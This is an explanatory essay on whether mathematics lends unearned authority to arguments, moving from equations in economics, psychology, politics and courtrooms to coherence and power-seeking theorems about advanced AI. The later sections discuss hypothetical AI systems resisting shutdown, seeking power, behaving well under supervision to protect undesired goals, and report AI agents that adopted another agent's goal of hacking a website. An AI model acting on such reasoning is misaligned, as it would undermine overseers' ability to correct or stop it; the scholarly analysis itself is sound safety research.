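The percentages are calculated from the published weights for a paper that would otherwise have an even chance of acceptance. Notation makes little difference at ICLR, where the decisions are on record. The larger figure for preprints is harder to interpret. Konan and colleagues inferred that a conference had rejected a preprint if it used the conference's template but did not appear in the proceedings. The accepted preprints were often versions uploaded after review, so authors may have added some of the extra notation while revising.

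These studies cannot separate good mathematics from bad. If reviewers reward useful derivations and mark down empty ones, the average effect could be small. Most reviewers at such conferences also have technical training, and in Eriksson's experiment, readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology showed no clear effect either.

Economists' careers provide some evidence. Quartz's *Economics papers have been getting a whole lot math-ier* describes a 2012 working paper by Miguel Espinosa, Carlos Rondon and Mauricio Romero. They counted the equations per paper of Nobel laureates, winners of other major prizes and professors picked at random from well-regarded departments. Equations had become more common over time, and in some cases economists with more mathematical training or output were more likely to win a Nobel. But a laureate's equations may have been the contribution that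 the committee honoured, so this is poor evidence that committees reward irrelevant mathematics.

### Complaints from inside the fields

Economists complained about empty mathematics long before Romer called it "mathiness" in 2015. In a 1982 letter to *Science*, the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief objected that economics journals were full of formulas leading from arbitrary assumptions to precise but irrelevant conclusions. Romer also charged that some authors used the gap between their words and their symbols to promote conclusions they already favoured. In *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (2016), he put much of the blame on deference to eminent economists. If that is right, readers accepted weak models because of who had built them, and the equations themselves may have had little effect on their judgment.

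In machine learning, Lipton and Steinhardt warned that vague definitions can hide problems in a theory, and that an appearance of technical depth can make a weak argument in the surrounding prose seem stronger. They offered as a better model a paper on counterfactual reasoning that covers a lot of mathematics but keeps connecting it to practical problems. Like Romer, they gave examples of bad writing but did not measure its effect on readers.

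Later work suggests that much of the mathematics in machine learning is useful. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) found that machine learning papers with more proofs took less time to reproduce, up to about one proof for every two pages. The relationship with equations per page was less simple, and the data did not cover purely theoretical papers. Authors who write proofs may also describe their methods more carefully, and this may save the time rather than the proofs themselves.

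Backreaction argues that the foundations of physics have too little rigorous mathematics. Where experiments offer little guidance, it says, theorists who rely on intuition lose track of their assumptions, such as the idea that a good theory should not need finely tuned numbers. More careful mathematics would force them to write these assumptions down.

### The positivity ratio

In 2005, the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the consultant Marcial Losada published *Positive Affect and the Complex Dynamics of Human Flourishing* in *American Psychologist*. They claimed that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by at least 2.9 to 1.

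That number came from equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had used in 1963 to describe a layer of fluid heated from below. In Lorenz's model, steady circulation becomes unstable when the heating passes a threshold, which depends on two constants. Lorenz used 10 for one, which describes the fluid, and 8/3 for the other, which describes the shape of the circulation. These values put the threshold at about 24.74. Losada had reinterpreted the heating as the connectedness of a business team. To turn the threshold into a ratio of emotions, one subtracts 17 and divides by 8/3:

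(24.74 − 17) ÷ 8/3 ≈ 2.9

If Lorenz had used 3 instead of 8/3, the threshold would have been 26.67 and the same recipe would have given a ratio of 3.2.

Fredrickson and Losada also had data from 188 people who recorded their emotions daily. Those who met the criteria for flourishing averaged a ratio above 2.9, and the others averaged below it. Any threshold between those two averages would have fitted equally well. The data supported a link between flourishing and a higher ratio, but not a tipping point at 2.9.

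Hundreds of papers cited the article, and in 2009 Fredrickson published a popular book recommending a ratio of 3 to 1. In 2013, Nicholas Brown, Alan Sokal and Harris Friedman published *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* in *American Psychologist*. They found no justification for applying Lorenz's equations to emotions. Brown was a part-time master's student who had grown suspicious of the mathematics, and Sokal was the physicist behind the 1996 hoax. Fredrickson then accepted that the model was questionable but defended the broader claim that higher ratios are better, within limits. The journal issued a correction withdrawing the model and its critical ratios.

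By the definitions used for the consultant's report, this was irrelevant mathematics. Nobody knows how the article would have fared without the equations, so its success isn't clear evidence of a large nonsense-math effect. It also had a welcome message, a respected psychologist as its first author and some real data, and a precise number is easy to remember and repeat, wherever it comes from. The equations may have done more to protect the claim than to promote it, since few readers of a psychology journal could have checked them.

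### Huntington's equations

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that modernisation can make countries unstable. Cities, schools and mass media raise people's expectations, a process Huntington called social mobilisation, and trouble follows if the economy and political institutions can't keep up. Huntington summarised the argument in three equations:

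- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

The mathematician Neal Koblitz attacked Huntington's equations in a 1981 essay, *Mathematics as Propaganda*. Huntington had given no units for the quantities in them and no way to measure them, so it was unclear what dividing one by another could mean. When members of the US National Academy of Sciences nominated Huntington in 1986, the Yale mathematician Serge Lang took up the criticism and campaigned against him. The academy rejected Huntington that year and again in 1987.

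Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate in economics who used mathematics extensively, defended Huntington in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 1988. Simon read the equations as statements about direction, for example that frustration rises with mobilisation and falls with development. On this reading, a reader only needs to rank countries as higher or lower on each measure to draw conclusions, such as that instability rises when mobilisation rises and other factors stay the same. Koblitz replied that anyone who writes a division sign is claiming more than direction.

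Simon's reading makes the equations meaningful, but readers can then infer little from them about the countries that interested Huntington most, where mobilisation and development rise together. If both were measurable, and mobilisation doubled while development grew by half, frustration would rise by a third, since 2 ÷ 1.5 is about 1.33. With rankings alone, we can't compare the two increases, so frustration could rise or fall.

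The equations take up less than a page of the book, and scholars who admired it may have admired its hundreds of pages of historical argument. A reader could skip the equations and lose almost nothing. Simon could certainly follow them, so he wasn't defending them out of awe at unfamiliar symbols. If anything, the equations hurt Huntington by making him easier for Lang to attack, although Lang and others also objected to his politics and to a passage that classed apartheid South Africa among "satisfied" societies.

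### Numbers in court

Lawyers have long worried that jurors will defer to numbers. The classic case is *People v. Collins*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1968. Witnesses to a robbery in Los Angeles had described a blonde woman with a ponytail who got into a partly yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested a married couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted the description. At the trial, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probability of several independent events is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then suggested a probability for each feature:

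| Feature | Suggested probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blonde hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted both defendants, but the state supreme court overturned Malcolm Collins's conviction. The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the probabilities, and the features were not independent, since most men with beards also have moustaches. Even if the figure had been correct, it would have been the chance that a random couple fitted the description, not the chance that the defendants were innocent. The court calculated that if 12 million couples might have been in the area and at least one fitted the description, the chance that another did too was more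 than 40 per cent.

The judges called mathematics "a veritable sorcerer in our computerized society" and warned against letting it cast a spell over jurors. They thought the case was close enough for the numbers to have affected the verdict. The numbers may have done so, but the jurors had also heard testimony about the robbery, and we can't tell from one verdict what they would have decided without the calculation. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), the legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued more generally that numbers would crowd out evidence that is harder to quantify.

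In psychologists' experiments, mock jurors mostly gave statistical evidence too little weight rather than too much. In *Bayes' Theorem in the Trial Process* (1988), David Faigman and A. J. Baglioni asked people how likely a defendant was to be guilty before and after they heard statistical evidence about blood types. Participants changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required. David Kaye and Jonathan Koehler's review of the research, *Can Jurors Understand Probabilistic Evidence?* (1991), found that underweighting was the general pattern.

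Suppose a juror thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and then learns that the defendant has the same blood type as the culprit, which 5 per cent of people share. The match is 20 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so the odds of guilt should rise from 1:3 to 20:3, or about 87 per cent. A juror who goes up only to 50 per cent has treated the match as only three times as likely if the defendant is guilty.

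William Thompson and Edward Schumann (1987) found that some mock jurors gave a match too much weight by treating its rarity as the chance of innocence, as the prosecutor in *Collins* had encouraged the jury to do. Others made the opposite mistake and dismissed a match as worthless because many other people would match too.

A cautious juror may also be more reasonable than the benchmark implies. If a DNA profile occurs in one person in a million, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 200 tests of innocent people, then a reported match is only about 200 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. A researcher who used the one-in-a-million figure would wrongly conclude that a juror who allowed for laboratory errors had underweighted the evidence.

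Jurors can accept a probability and still decline to act on it. In experiments on what lawyers call naked statistical evidence, Gary Wells (1992) described a bus accident in which one company owned 80 per cent of the buses on the road. Participants generally agreed that there was an 80 per cent chance the company's bus was responsible, but few would hold the company liable. Many more would hold it liable based on testimony from a witness who was right 80 per cent of the time.

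## What do coherence theorems and expected utility show about advanced AI?

Writers who warn about advanced AI often use theorems about rational choice to predict how it will behave. Unlike the equation in the 2012 experiment, these theorems make sense and are relevant, since they concern how agents choose. People disagree about how much of the prediction they support.

### Expected utility and the theorem behind it

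Suppose a courier puts a value of 10 on delivering a parcel on time, 6 on delivering it an hour late and 0 on not delivering it. The back road always makes the courier an hour late. The motorway gives a 70 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 30 per cent chance of getting stuck and not delivering. An option's expected utility is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected utility is 6 for the back road and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 for the motorway, so a courier who maximises expected utility takes the motorway. If the chance of getting stuck rose to 50 per cent, the motorway's expected utility would fall to 5 and the back road would be better.

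In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to work out these values, or utilities, from an agent's preferences. Utilities are not amounts of money or pleasure. If we set non-delivery at 0 and punctual delivery at 10, we can ask the courier what chance of arriving on time, with no delivery otherwise, would be exactly as good as arriving an hour late for certain. If the answer is 60 per cent, the utility of arriving an hour late is 6. The 0 and 10 are arbitrary, like the numbers a temperature scale assigns to the freezing and boiling points of water.

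This works only if the agent's preferences are orderly enough. Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered preferences among lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and stated the conditions as axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
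- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, a gamble between A and C is better than B when A is likely enough, and worse than B when C is likely enough, without either being certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same goes for any other odds.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth axiom, reduction, which requires the agent to treat a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries like a single lottery with the same overall chances. Other versions build this into the definition of a lottery.

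The theorem can apply to an agent that doesn't do any calculations. It also doesn't limit what the agent can value, so a courier who wanted to lose every parcel could satisfy all the axioms.

### From the axioms to dangerous AI

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley used this idea to reconstruct the argument from AI risk writing in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). With the further step that authors usually add, it runs:

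1. If we can't represent an agent as maximising expected utility, the agent is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.
4. Agents like this are likely to pursue goals in dangerous ways, for example by acquiring power or resisting shutdown.

A theorem that established the opening premise would be a coherence theorem in Thornley's sense. Thornley traces the claim that such a theorem exists to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro.

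Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, explained the reasoning for a wide readership in his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He describes the theorems as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", and thinks that no rival to expected utility has nearly as many theorems behind it. A reader who can't check the theorems may well be impressed by their number. But Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that the essay contains no proofs, only intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist. His conclusion is also more cautious than the argument above. He holds that, barring special cases, a sufficiently advanced AI would look to us at least approximately like an expected-utility maximiser if we couldn't see it going round in circles.

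### How to pump money out of an agent

Yudkowsky imagines someone with circular preferences, who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The person then accepts a free swap to onion and another free swap to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Keeping the mushroom slice would have been better, so the strategy is dominated. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

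Another of Yudkowsky's examples concerns independence. Many people would choose a guaranteed $1 million over a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but a 45 per cent chance of $5 million over a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of *a* and $5 million a utility of *b*. The first choice requires *a* to be greater than 0.9*b*. The second requires 0.45*b* to be greater than 0.5*a*, which means 0.9*b* is greater than *a*, so no utilities can satisfy both.

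Yudkowsky exploits these preferences with a switch and a coin toss. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whichever option the switch is set to. The switch starts at A, the certain $1 million. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B to a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A becomes a certain $1 million and B a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the person pays another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch at A would have saved one penny on heads and two on tails.

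The person could avoid the loss and keep both preferences by foreseeing the second payment and refusing to make the first. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) treats independence as the axiom to challenge because the theorem's structure depends mostly on it, and calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial.

No known money pump produces a sure loss from a violation of continuity. Suppose an AI system would pay a penny to remove any risk of killing someone, whether one in ten or one in a billion, and would not accept even the smallest such risk for any benefit. This system violates continuity, but each penny it spends buys a reduction in risk that it prefers to the penny, so it gets something for its money even if the spending may seem extravagant.

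### Can an agent leave some options unranked?

Thornley disputes completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If the person were indifferent between the two, they would prefer the egg once a dollar was added to it. But they may still be unable to rank the album against the egg with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such a gap violates completeness. The gap remains even if the agent has to pick something, since it can pick arbitrarily.

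The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the plain egg (A), but can't rank either against the album (B). It starts with A+, and somebody offers to exchange it for B. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. Somebody then offers A for B, and it may accept again. It now has A when it could have kept A+, which is a dominated result.

However, the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. *Absolutist AI* (2023), which discusses AI systems with absolute constraints, makes the same point, citing work by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. We can show that agents with incomplete preferences may choose dominated strategies, but not that they must. Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the possibility, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it turned down earlier. An agent that has given up A+ for B then refuses A, because A is worse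 than A+. By its own preferences, it loses nothing by refusing, since it doesn't prefer A to B.

The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead. Such an agent would not enter a sequence of trades in which every final option was worse than something it had given up, so it would always have an acceptable option left.

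Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which incomplete preferences do force a loss. It depends on the principle that only the options still ahead can affect whether a choice is rational. Thornley replies that a prediction about AI instead needs the premise that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. An AI system with a memory has a good reason not to ignore them. The rest of the argument also depends on completeness, because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume it.

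A reader of Thornley's post found a flaw in the rule. Suppose an agent turns down a sure $50 for a ticket with a 90 per cent chance of $100, and the ticket loses. Someone then offers $49 for the worthless ticket. The original rule would require the agent to refuse, because $49 is worse than the $50 it turned down. Thornley accepted the point and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new about the uncertain outcomes since the earlier choice.

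Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, argued that an agent following the rule would look from outside as if its preferences were complete. For instance, after giving up A+ for B, it acts as if B is better than A. Thornley agreed that an agent with a wide enough range of past choices would have to act this way, but noted that the agent might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it. Even then, the order in which offers arrived would determine much of the final ranking, so the theorem would be little help in predicting it.

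Other researchers have reached similar results more formally. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that Petersen (2023) devised a rule for choices over time that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Such agents can also be described mathematically using several utility functions instead of one, where the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. One function might give A+, A and B the values 11, 10 and 5, and another 2, 1 and 5. Both rank A+ above A, but they disagree about whether B is better or worse than the other two.

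If agents can safely leave options unranked, designers might use this property. In 2024, Thornley proposed training AI systems to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to influence the timing. If capable agents could not avoid having complete preferences, the effects of this training would probably not last.

### Is the dispute only about a label?

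Several commenters objected to Thornley's title, saying that the theorems are real and concern coherence in an ordinary sense of the word. One compared the post to an article denying that there are theorems showing perfect voting systems are impossible, on the grounds that the theorems' assumptions don't always hold. The same commenter doubted that most of the writers Thornley criticised had claimed that every advanced AI must maximise expected utility.

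The title does invite misunderstanding, but changing the label doesn't repair the argument. Thornley was denying something fairly modest, that a theorem shows every agent we can't represent in this way to be liable to a dominated choice in at least one situation. The results that writers usually cite don't establish this:

| Result | What it shows | Does it concern dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|
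| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms match expected utility | No |
| Savage | The same for another set of axioms, with probabilities worked out from preferences | No |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | No |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can be led into bets that lose for certain | Yes, but they constrain beliefs and not preferences |
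| Complete class theorem | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities | Yes, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument behind the essay's examples. It assumes an agent that can already rank the results of its actions in every possible situation, and shows that an undominated policy must weigh those situations as if assigning them probabilities. That is a substantial result about handling uncertainty, but it can't show that an agent must rank everything, because it assumes that the agent does.

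Not everyone who raises these objections is sceptical about AI risk. Thornley wrote the post during a philosophy fellowship run by the Center for AI Safety, and called the coherence argument a moderately important part of the case for existential risk. Thornley's rejection of the step is therefore stronger evidence against it than a sceptic's would be.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that even if the argument succeeded and we could represent all advanced AIs as expected-utility maximisers, we would have learned almost nothing about how they behave.

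A robot that only twitches, first left, then left again, then right, maximises a utility function that awards one point whenever the robot does what it in fact does, given everything that has happened so far, and no points otherwise. The robot scores three out of three, and any other sequence of movements would score less. A function like this can be constructed for any other behaviour, such as always picking the option that begins with the letter A. Shah therefore calls the requirement that an AI maximise some utility function a "vacuous constraint". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if it applies to histories of actions.

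The construction depends on assigning utility to whole histories. Someone who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the original slice of pizza has made a mistake if their utility depends only on the final slice and the money left. But if it depends on the whole sequence, they may have enjoyed the swaps, just as someone who buys a flight to Paris and a flight home may value the trip and hasn't been exploited by the airline.

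Shah's objection is compatible with Thornley's because they concern different kinds of preferences. Shah can represent any observed behaviour as maximising utility if the agent's preferences are about whole histories, so maximising utility in this sense is no sign of danger. Thornley describes agents with preferences about things like slices of pizza or eggs that can't be represented as maximising utility. Maximising expected utility is a real restriction on such preferences, but an agent can avoid money pumps without obeying it. Anyone who wants to predict an AI system's behaviour must therefore first say what it cares about, which can't be derived from the theorems.

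One possible reply is that training would remove such strange preferences. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for good results, so training would change a system that scored badly because it wasted its resources running in circles. This seems a good reason to expect many AI systems to care about outcomes, but it comes from how developers train systems and applies only as far as they reward outcomes. *Absolutist AI* points out that developers could base rewards on something other than the value of outcomes. Shah accepts that people may well build goal-directed systems, and expects an agent with an explicit utility function to pursue goals most of the time, but treats this as a separate argument that needs facts about people and engineering.

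### Pressure towards coherence

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), called Shah's reasoning technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace replied more fully in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Shah had shown that coherence doesn't logically rule out any behaviour, but Grace pointed out that it could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

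Grace also distinguishes behaviour that someone could describe as coherent from behaviour that fits an agent's actual preferences. In one example, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then saves a dollar by agreeing that the owner will go only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. We could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence, but an assistant that wants its owner to have money and a good membership has a reason to change how it makes such choices.

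Pressure to become coherent could come from the agent itself, from developers who select systems that work well, or from competition with less wasteful systems. Grace expects an agent that corrects itself to make its original preferences tidier, rather than adopt an unrelated goal such as twitching. For instance, an agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve. It would then waste less effort working against itself and pursue its aims more effectively.

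This is a plausible argument for expecting more goal-directed AI, but Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. People still make the inconsistent choices about $1 million and $5 million, even though humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to improve. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, adds that some possible systems may have no preferences of the relevant kind, in which case the pressure wouldn't apply to them.

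Coherence also has drawbacks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argued in 2023 that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can be burdensome and bring only limited benefits. Checking thousands of preferences for consistency takes computing time, and an agent that nobody is trying to exploit may lose only a few pennies by leaving inconsistencies in place. A capable system might therefore correct only the inconsistencies that cause large losses. Its behaviour in important matters could still be close enough to expected-utility maximisation for the model to be useful, which is all that Yudkowsky's more careful wording requires.

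### Which premise does the mathematics support?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves that preferences satisfying its four axioms can be represented by expected utility. Money-pump arguments give some reason to expect a capable agent to avoid certain inconsistencies, especially circular preferences about things it would pay for. The theorems therefore pass the deletion test, because without them we would have less reason to model a consistent agent with a single utility function or to expect it to weigh uncertain outcomes by their probabilities.

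But this mathematics alone doesn't prove that advanced AI will be dangerous, just as the consultant's proof about working from home relied on the assumption that people would keep up their pace. The coherence argument assumes that an AI system will have preferences about outcomes in the world, that it will avoid losses by ranking all its options rather than by remembering what it turned down, and that its goals will make it dangerous to people. The power-seeking theorems partly address the last assumption, but whether the others hold depends on how developers build and train AI systems.

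Lay readers can follow evidence about those assumptions without understanding the axioms. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent, not from a human. Readers don't need to know whether those agents had complete preferences to see that AI systems can already pursue a harmful goal. An observation like this is more direct evidence that advanced AI will pursue goals than a theorem about lotteries is.

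## What do power-seeking theorems show about advanced AI?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of instrumental convergence in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. Bostrom argued that some means would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The usual example is staying in operation, since a robot can't fetch coffee or make paperclips once somebody switches it off. Other candidates include money, computing power and information. Most of these are forms of power in a broad sense.

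If Bostrom is right, we could predict some dangerous behaviour without knowing an AI system's final goals. That would help support the coherence argument's assumption that an agent's goals will make it dangerous. Bostrom argued for the thesis in words, and several researchers have since tried to prove versions of it.

### States, actions and rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model from reinforcement learning. The model has a finite number of states, such as "robot in the kitchen, kettle off", and the agent always knows which one it is in. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, either for certain or with some probability. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

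Later rewards usually count for less. At a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10. As the rate approaches 1, the rewards along the way matter less compared with where the agent ends up. The paper's result about shutdown concerns this limit, in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward.

A state's power is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent would get from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state and gets 1/2 per step on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3 on average, and one that can settle in the best of three gets 3/4.

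The paper's title says that optimal policies "tend to" seek power. There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues need a way to count them. They take any one reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal over another if, whichever reward function they start with, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the first action as favour the second.

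### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

A hypothetical household robot is rewarded only for its final state. It can shut down, or it can stay on and settle in the kitchen, the garden or the garage. These four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible assignments.

| State with the highest reward | Number of assignments | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
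| Off | 6 | Shut down |
| Kitchen | 6 | Stay on |
| Garden | 6 | Stay on |
| Garage | 6 | Stay on |

Shutdown is best in 6 assignments and staying on is best in 18. The size of the rewards makes no difference, so these counts would be the same if the top reward were 1,000. With 99 places to settle instead of three, shutdown would be best in 1 per cent of assignments.

Turner and colleagues proved that the same pattern holds in much more complicated environments. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most shufflings of any reward function therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual scoring.

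The theorem counts reward assignments, not trained systems. Under 18 of the 24 assignments, the robot avoids shutting down. If a developer picks one of the other six and the robot follows it, the robot shuts down every time. The 18 out of 24 would be a probability only if all the assignments were equally likely, and Turner and colleagues warn in a footnote that some may be more likely than others. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

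The result is not true by definition, even if power means the ability to get what one wants. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where seeking power is not optimal for most goals. One route leads directly to a point from which the agent can reach two final states. The other leads to a point from which it can reach those two, by a longer path, and also a third. The second route gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the first is optimal for two-thirds of goals because it is quicker.

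Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover optimal agents that can observe their whole environment, and that most real tasks allow neither optimal behavior nor full observation. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

### Agents that are not optimal

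*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its goal, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

The proof works like the count for the household robot. In each of the six assignments where shutdown has the top reward, swapping that reward with the kitchen's, the garden's or the garage's produces three assignments in which staying on is best. No two swaps give the same result, so staying on is best in at least 6 × 3 = 18 assignments. In general, if every setting that leads to one outcome has *n* such variants that lead to another, and all the variants are different, at least *n* times as many settings lead to the second outcome.

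The result also holds for a robot that chooses badly. One that always went to the state with the *lowest* reward would still shut down in 6 cases out of 24. But the theorem doesn't apply to a robot that shuts down whatever its settings are, because changing its goal can't redirect it.

The result also depends on whether the agent is rewarded for where it ends up or for the moves it makes. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that all but climbing down a ladder are fatal. Most reward assignments favour the ladder if the rewards are for where the agent ends up, but four-fifths favour a fatal move if the rewards are for the moves themselves. Shah's twitching robot raised a similar problem for coherence arguments, because an agent that values particular movements for their own sake has no general reason to survive.

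Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to produce more retargetable systems. An older algorithm called DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. A better explorer might find a sword in another room, and then raising the reward for swords could get it to leave. On this view, we can learn little about strong systems from the fact that weak ones don't resist shutdown. This is plausible, but developers may also find it easier to redirect a more retargetable system towards shutting down when asked.

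### Does training leave the goal to chance?

Developers train a system until it behaves as they want. This rules out many goals, so the system's goals are not picked at random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether most of the remaining goals would still favour avoiding shutdown.

These theorems cover every reward function for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. Its behaviour was consistent with both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

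Now suppose the agent faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards of the new states, so we can shuffle those rewards and the resulting goals will still fit its behaviour in training. The same arithmetic then applies as for the household robot. If the agent gives enough weight to the future and there are *n* new states that it can reach and keep returning to, at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 of these goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is at least 75 per cent.

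This shows that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out a goal that favours resisting shutdown. To conclude that a trained agent will *probably* resist, Krakovna and Kramar need to assume that training picks at random from the goals that fit. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, but it is hard to believe of real training. The CoinRun agent kept running to the end of the level, as it had before, rather than valuing new positions arbitrarily.

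Counting the functions that fit the training data can give very wrong predictions about what a neural network will learn. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) quotes an example in which researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible ones. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets most of the others wrong, so choosing one of these functions at random would almost certainly produce a network that can't add. But trained networks do learn to add. The example comes from a critique of a different counting argument, about whether AI systems will deceive their developers, but it is an equally good reason not to treat a count of possible goals as a forecast.

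Someone who expects training to produce power-seeking therefore needs an argument about training itself. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with undesirable goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would reinforce the undesirable goals behind it, and it might seek power more directly once training was over. This is a possible mechanism rather than a theorem, and how strongly it supports the expectation of power-seeking depends on whether systems acquire such goals.

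### From useful power to catastrophe

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed criticism of the theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's statement and argues that the case for catastrophe needs a third:

- Goal realisation: power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
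- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail. Similarly, power might be useful to an AI system but not worth disempowering humanity for.

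Thorstad first objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns the wrong premise. It is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do without taking over the world. The theorem would support catastrophic goal pursuit if agents had to disempower everyone to stay on, but nobody has shown that. It is also not obvious that an agent keeps the most options open by disempowering people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's suggestion that this might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

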